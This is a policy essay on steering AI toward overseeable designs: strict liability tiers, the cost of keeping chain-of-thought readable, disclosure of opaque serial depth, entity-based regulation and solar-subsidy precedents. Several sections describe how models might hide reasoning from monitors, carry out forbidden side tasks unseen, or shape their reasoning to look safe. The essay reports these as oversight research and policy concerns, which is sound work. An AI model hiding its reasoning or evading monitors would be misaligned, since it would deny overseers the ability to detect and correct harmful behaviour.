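Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a different paradigm to emerge whatever happens to language models. In his view, language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. He takes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that a much more powerful learning method exists and is simple enough for a small genome to specify. He thinks researchers experimenting with toy models could find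 it, and that it might need only about as much hardware as a gaming computer. If he is right, a charge on language models would have little effect on whether the new paradigm arrives, and overseers could not count on its systems to write their reasoning in English.

Byrnes's critics reply that very profitable technologies seldom appear without weaker versions that people notice first. They also say that a new method might build on language models, and that rewarding those models for solving problems a computer can check may take them past human knowledge, as it since has in mathematics. One person in the same debate estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computing would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. It is 3% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could train a system of the kind Byrnes expects without triggering the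 duties that apply to the largest language models.

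## Using legal costs to favour systems that are easier to oversee

Governments could also deliberately set legal costs lower for companies whose systems people can oversee. Under some proposals, companies would pay more for autonomous systems. Others would protect readable reasoning, and one is meant to keep the law from favouring any design. How well each would work depends on who pays, what triggers the payment and how a company could get around it.

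### Strict liability with exemptions for tools

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks combining all three traits would let AI replace people and escape their control. He worries less about systems with only one of them. A driverless car is autonomous, GPT-4 is general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent at one task.

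The law would treat building or running such a system as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts already treat blasting with explosives. An injured person could claim full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

A developer would return to ordinary liability if its system was weak, narrow or passive, if the system used far less computing than the legal maximum, or if the developer could show that it was safe and controllable. In the United States, ordinary liability usually requires proof of carelessness. A passive system can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes. For most of these exemptions, the developer would need a government agency or accredited auditor to approve its safety case, an argument backed by evidence.

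Suppose a company's agents do $100 million of damage a year and victims could prove carelessness in a fifth of cases (invented figures). The company would expect to pay $20 million under ordinary liability and $100 million under strict liability. An exemption from strict liability for less autonomous systems would therefore be worth up to $80 million a year to a company that could do the same business with one.

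Aguirre adds licensing rules that become stricter as a system acquires more of the three traits.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, proof of control and a permanent off switch |
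| 4 | Above 10²⁷ training operations, or 10²⁰ operations a second in use | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

A chatbot built on one of today's leading language models would be in tier 3, the same tier as an agent. These models are general and match experts at the tasks they do best, which would put the chatbot in tier 2 if it did not also count as autonomous. But Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily adapt it to carry out long tasks, and a developer can turn a chat model into an agent by giving it tools. The tiers would therefore not reverse the tilt towards agents that critics of chatbot rules fear, because a chatbot's maker would save nothing by leaving out the tools. To reach a lower tier, the company would need a model that is hard to turn into an agent, which would mean giving up the market for agents.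 A robot that only sorts parcels would stay in tier 1.

This wide definition makes the scheme hard to avoid. A button that asks the user to confirm each action would not make an agent passive, because anyone could remove it. Distilling a large model into a smaller one would not help either, because Aguirre adds the computing that trained the large model to the smaller model's total. Bankruptcy is a bigger gap. An injured person could claim from any responsible company, so a rich developer would have to pay the damages that a poor start-up could not. But the developer might then refuse to supply even careful customers, as DuPont did with makers of permanent implants. No company could pay for a catastrophe. Gans accepts that very large harm strengthens the case for a ban rather than liability, and Aguirre's tier 4 is such a ban.

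Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that strict liability encourages care only if care can reduce the risk. Nobody can predict in detail what an autonomous agent will do, so Leicht thinks the threat of damages could stop companies from releasing agents at all. Damages also ignore benefits, so the maker of a system that helps a million people and injures ten still pays for the ten injuries. Aguirre could accept that liability might stop companies from releasing agents, since he wants to discourage highly autonomous systems. He and Leicht disagree about how much people would lose without such systems. Aguirre expects narrower tools to deliver most of what people want from AI.

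### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

A developer can make a model harder to oversee without making it more autonomous, by letting it do more of its reasoning internally. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo weigh the cost of keeping reasoning readable, which they call the monitorability tax, against the benefit to society. Because the developer bears this cost while the public shares the benefit, each company may give up readable reasoning for fear that a rival will do so first.

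The proposed remedy depends on how much developers lose by keeping their models' reasoning readable. If they lose little, companies could agree to keep it readable. If they lose more, a government could require readable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If this would make one country's developers fall behind foreign ones, governments would need an international agreement.

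Nobody knows how much less efficient readable reasoning will be than hidden reasoning. Delaney informally asked technical AI safety researchers how large the gap would be by the time AI matches people at most intellectual work. The median answer was tenfold, but they disagreed enormously. Suppose a model with hidden reasoning completes a task for 1 cent of computing and a readable one needs 10 cents. Over a billion tasks a year, staying readable costs an extra $90 million. To make readable reasoning the cheaper choice, a government would have to charge more than 9 cents for every task done without it. The €1.4 million that The Future Society estimated for testing and documenting one very large model would make almost no difference. With a threefold gap, the extra cost falls to $20 million, but Delaney guesses that hidden reasoning would win anyway if the gap were much larger than that.

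A purchasing rule has a different weakness. A developer could sell officials a readable model and everyone else a cheaper one, much as Netscape sold two versions of its browser.

Research might instead reduce what developers give up to keep a system easy to oversee. OpenAI found that monitors caught more when they could also read a model's reasoning in reply to follow-up questions about its answer. The gain was largest for models that had reasoned only briefly, and the developer needs the extra computing only when it wants a closer look. Delaney suggests paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training so that the model does not come to rely on strange phrases.

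Delaney, the report's lead author, was less confident when announcing it. The report concentrates on new designs that reason without text. But while the team was finishing it, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published hard-to-decipher reasoning from OpenAI's o3. A ban on new designs would not have prevented that. Delaney also fears that companies might keep to an agreement for a few years and then abandon it together. If hidden reasoning were ten times as efficient, and efficiency normally improves fourfold a year, abandoning the agreement would bring about 20 months of progress at once. Delaney still leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning.

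### Making companies report hidden reasoning

The trade-off became public in September 2026, when the press reported a looped design in GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried mainly about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

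Outsiders could not check Pachocki's figure. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models (how much a model can compute between readable steps). The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. Companies would not have to reveal their designs, because outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, who could also report problems to the evaluators. Companies would also test whether they could train a model to carry out a forbidden side task without revealing it in its reasoning.

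Davies and Bearman ask for five disclosures: outside access to raw reasoning and relevant design details, a score for how easily people can follow the written reasoning, tests of whether it reflects the model's real reasoning, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much better monitors do when they can read it. One of the tests rewords a model's reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording was probably carrying information that a reader would not notice. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but at least one of them has reported each.

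These reports take staff time and risk leaking the developer's methods. They do not make a readable model cheaper to run, but they would influence companies through reputation and by assuring each that its competitors have not secretly switched. The evidence on reputation so far is discouraging. OpenAI acknowledged Astra's decline in monitorability, drew heavy scrutiny, including from a US senator, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

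Making a model's reasoning public can also make it less useful for oversight. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can see a model's reasoning, its developer may come under pressure to train that reasoning to look safe, partly to avoid legal trouble. Strict liability could add to the pressure if courts used the reasoning as evidence against the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". Davies and Bearman propose showing raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, mainly to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information private, which would also ease the pressure. But OpenAI reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models, so even reasoning that nobody has trained to look safe may become less reliable.

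Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Under the EU's code of practice, reports on monitorability go to the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Illinois now has a transparency law for the most powerful models, as do California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that US senators proposed in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Legislators could add disclosure of opaque serial depth to any of these measures.

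### Rules that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of models or uses in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the past year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that triggers based on models go out of date and are hard to define. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at programming and mathematics. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that another AI system used to discover a new design. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse, because a developer could avoid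 the law by not looking for the behaviour.

Rules on how AI is used can cover too much. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad. Users also can't do much about a model that learned to deceive during training.

A company above the $1 billion line stays above it if it moves engineers from chatbots to agents, replaces training compute with inference compute or stops using written reasoning, so the trigger gives it no reason to do any of these things. The trigger does favour some paradigms, though. The sample law covers systems trained on extensive and diverse data for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a driverless-car company would be outside it however much it spent. A developer whose system learned only from reward, without human data, could argue that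 it was outside too. Start-ups that have raised about $1 billion and will spend it over several years would also be exempt, and they include the best-known developers of new paradigms.

A law's duties can also favour one kind of system. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether a covered company should only have to publish information or should face inspections like those at nuclear plants. If the law required long tests for agents and short ones for chatbots, it would favour chatbots even though its trigger did not.

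A developer might try to split its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below the regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. Dangerous abilities may also spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure in response, but have no good answer to how governments should regulate those developers.

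### Rules on products and the case for waiting

Leicht also favours rules on companies, because he thinks rules on products would gradually stifle a general technology. Campaigners against scams, biological weapons and job losses each notice one harm and ask for one rule, and nobody weighs the rules against the benefits they block. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal. Product rules also miss harms from models that a company uses only internally, and effects that build up across many products. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, no check on a single phone or app would have revealed it.

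Leicht accepts that his approach would allow some scams and other harms that product rules might have prevented. That matters in the companion chatbot cases, where plaintiffs object to how one company designed one product. Ordinary courts can deal with some of these harms afterwards, and in its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California is trying to apply general law to a model that OpenAI was testing internally.

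*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy rules for now and spending almost without limit on governments' ability to regulate later. It calls for reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and more testing expertise in government. It also points out how often officials have misjudged new technology. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to limit copying and pay royalties, but the law did not cover personal computers, and their spread soon made it mostly obsolete. SB 1047 similarly applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months DeepSeek had trained the model behind its R1 system with a final run that cost far less. Europe's support for diesel cars did steer the market, but towards the wrong technology.

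The main argument against waiting is path dependence. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the further the cleaner technology falls behind, the more a government has to spend to redirect research. If hidden reasoning became standard, a later government would face the same kind of cost. Winter and Bullock recognise that institutions take years to build, but they note that regulation is also path-dependent, so an early mistake may be hard to reverse. Reports on opaque serial depth would be useful whether one favours acting early or waiting, because they would show how fast designs are changing before governments decide whether to make that shift more expensive.

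### Can anyone steer toward a safer paradigm?

Greenblatt doubts that anyone can steer AI away from generative models and agents towards something safer. The alternative would have to compete with them, which he thinks would be very hard, and he expects other safety work to be more feasible and to help a great deal. He thinks it would be very difficult to make the eventual paradigm both quite different and safer, though he doesn't assume that powerful AI will come from a simple extension of today's methods. His alarm about Astra is consistent with this, because keeping a feature that leading models already have is a smaller demand than changing paradigms.

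Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another AI safety researcher, agrees and extends the doubt to technology in general. When a profitable technology does harm, he says, people are tempted to develop a safe substitute that is slightly less competitive. He thinks this approach overestimates how much control governments and societies have, and appeals to people partly because it sounds virtuous. Plastic billiard balls helped to save elephants, but they replaced ivory because they were far cheaper. He thinks it usually works better to reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, restrict the technology or use a competitive alternative that already exists. For climate change, his examples are nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet).

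One reply was that only a weaker form of his argument is right, because steering can work but the same effort would achieve more elsewhere.

### Did policy make solar power cheap?

Gietelink Oldenziel calls solar power the best counterexample, but argues that it still supplies only about 2% of the world's energy and that subsidies probably mattered much less than general technological progress and market forces. Another participant replied that renewables provide about 40% in the European Union, but Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out that this figure covers only electricity.

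His 2% is about right. The energy think tank Ember put solar at 6.9% of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8% in the first half of 2025. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so 8.8% of it is a little under 2% of the total. But solar output has recently doubled about every three years, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting when growth will slow. Winter and Bullock note that the International Energy Agency repeatedly expected growth to level off or fall while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

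His claim about the role of policy is weaker. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the demand. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60% of the 97% fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) estimates that subsidies raised the number of panels installed worldwide by 49% from 2010 to 2015, not counting the effect of the extra innovation they caused.

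Gietelink Oldenziel also doubted that wind power would ever compete without large subsidies. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that in 2024, electricity from new onshore wind farms cost about half as much as electricity from the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants, although that comparison leaves out the cost of backup for calm days.

Policy therefore did make a cleaner technology competitive, but it has not yet reduced world consumption of fossil fuels, which reached a record in 2024. The precedent is also weaker for AI. Solar took decades to become cheap, whereas reasoning models spread through the industry within months. Solar and coal produce the same electricity, so buyers switch when the price falls. A customer who wants an agent to run a company's accounts may not accept a tool that only gives advice, even at a much lower price. Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that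 the government could never stop intervening when substitutes are this weak.

Readable reasoning fits the solar example better. A customer who receives the same finished work may not care whether the model wrote out its steps. If research made readable models nearly as cheap as the alternatives, customers would have little reason to prefer hidden reasoning.

### When development moves abroad

If a government raises costs, developers may just move the work elsewhere, as RSA Data Security moved some of its programming to Brisbane. Liability for injuries to a country's residents applies wherever the developer is, provided that it sells or has assets in that country, so moving its engineers saves it little. A rule on how developers train or design models is easier to escape by moving. A foreign company could also publish an unreadable model that anyone can download, and then the only people in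 the country who could be sued would be its users.

Aguirre would widen the law's reach by applying a pause on training above his cap to any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Delaney thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be difficult but possible if both decided that reading a model's reasoning was in their interest.

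While legal costs can push developers to relocate, subsidies can spread a favoured technology abroad. Gerarden found that when one country subsidised solar panels, installations rose elsewhere too, because manufacturers that sold worldwide had more reason to cut their costs. If a government funded research that made readable reasoning cheaper and published the results, foreign developers could save money by using them, without any enforcement abroad.
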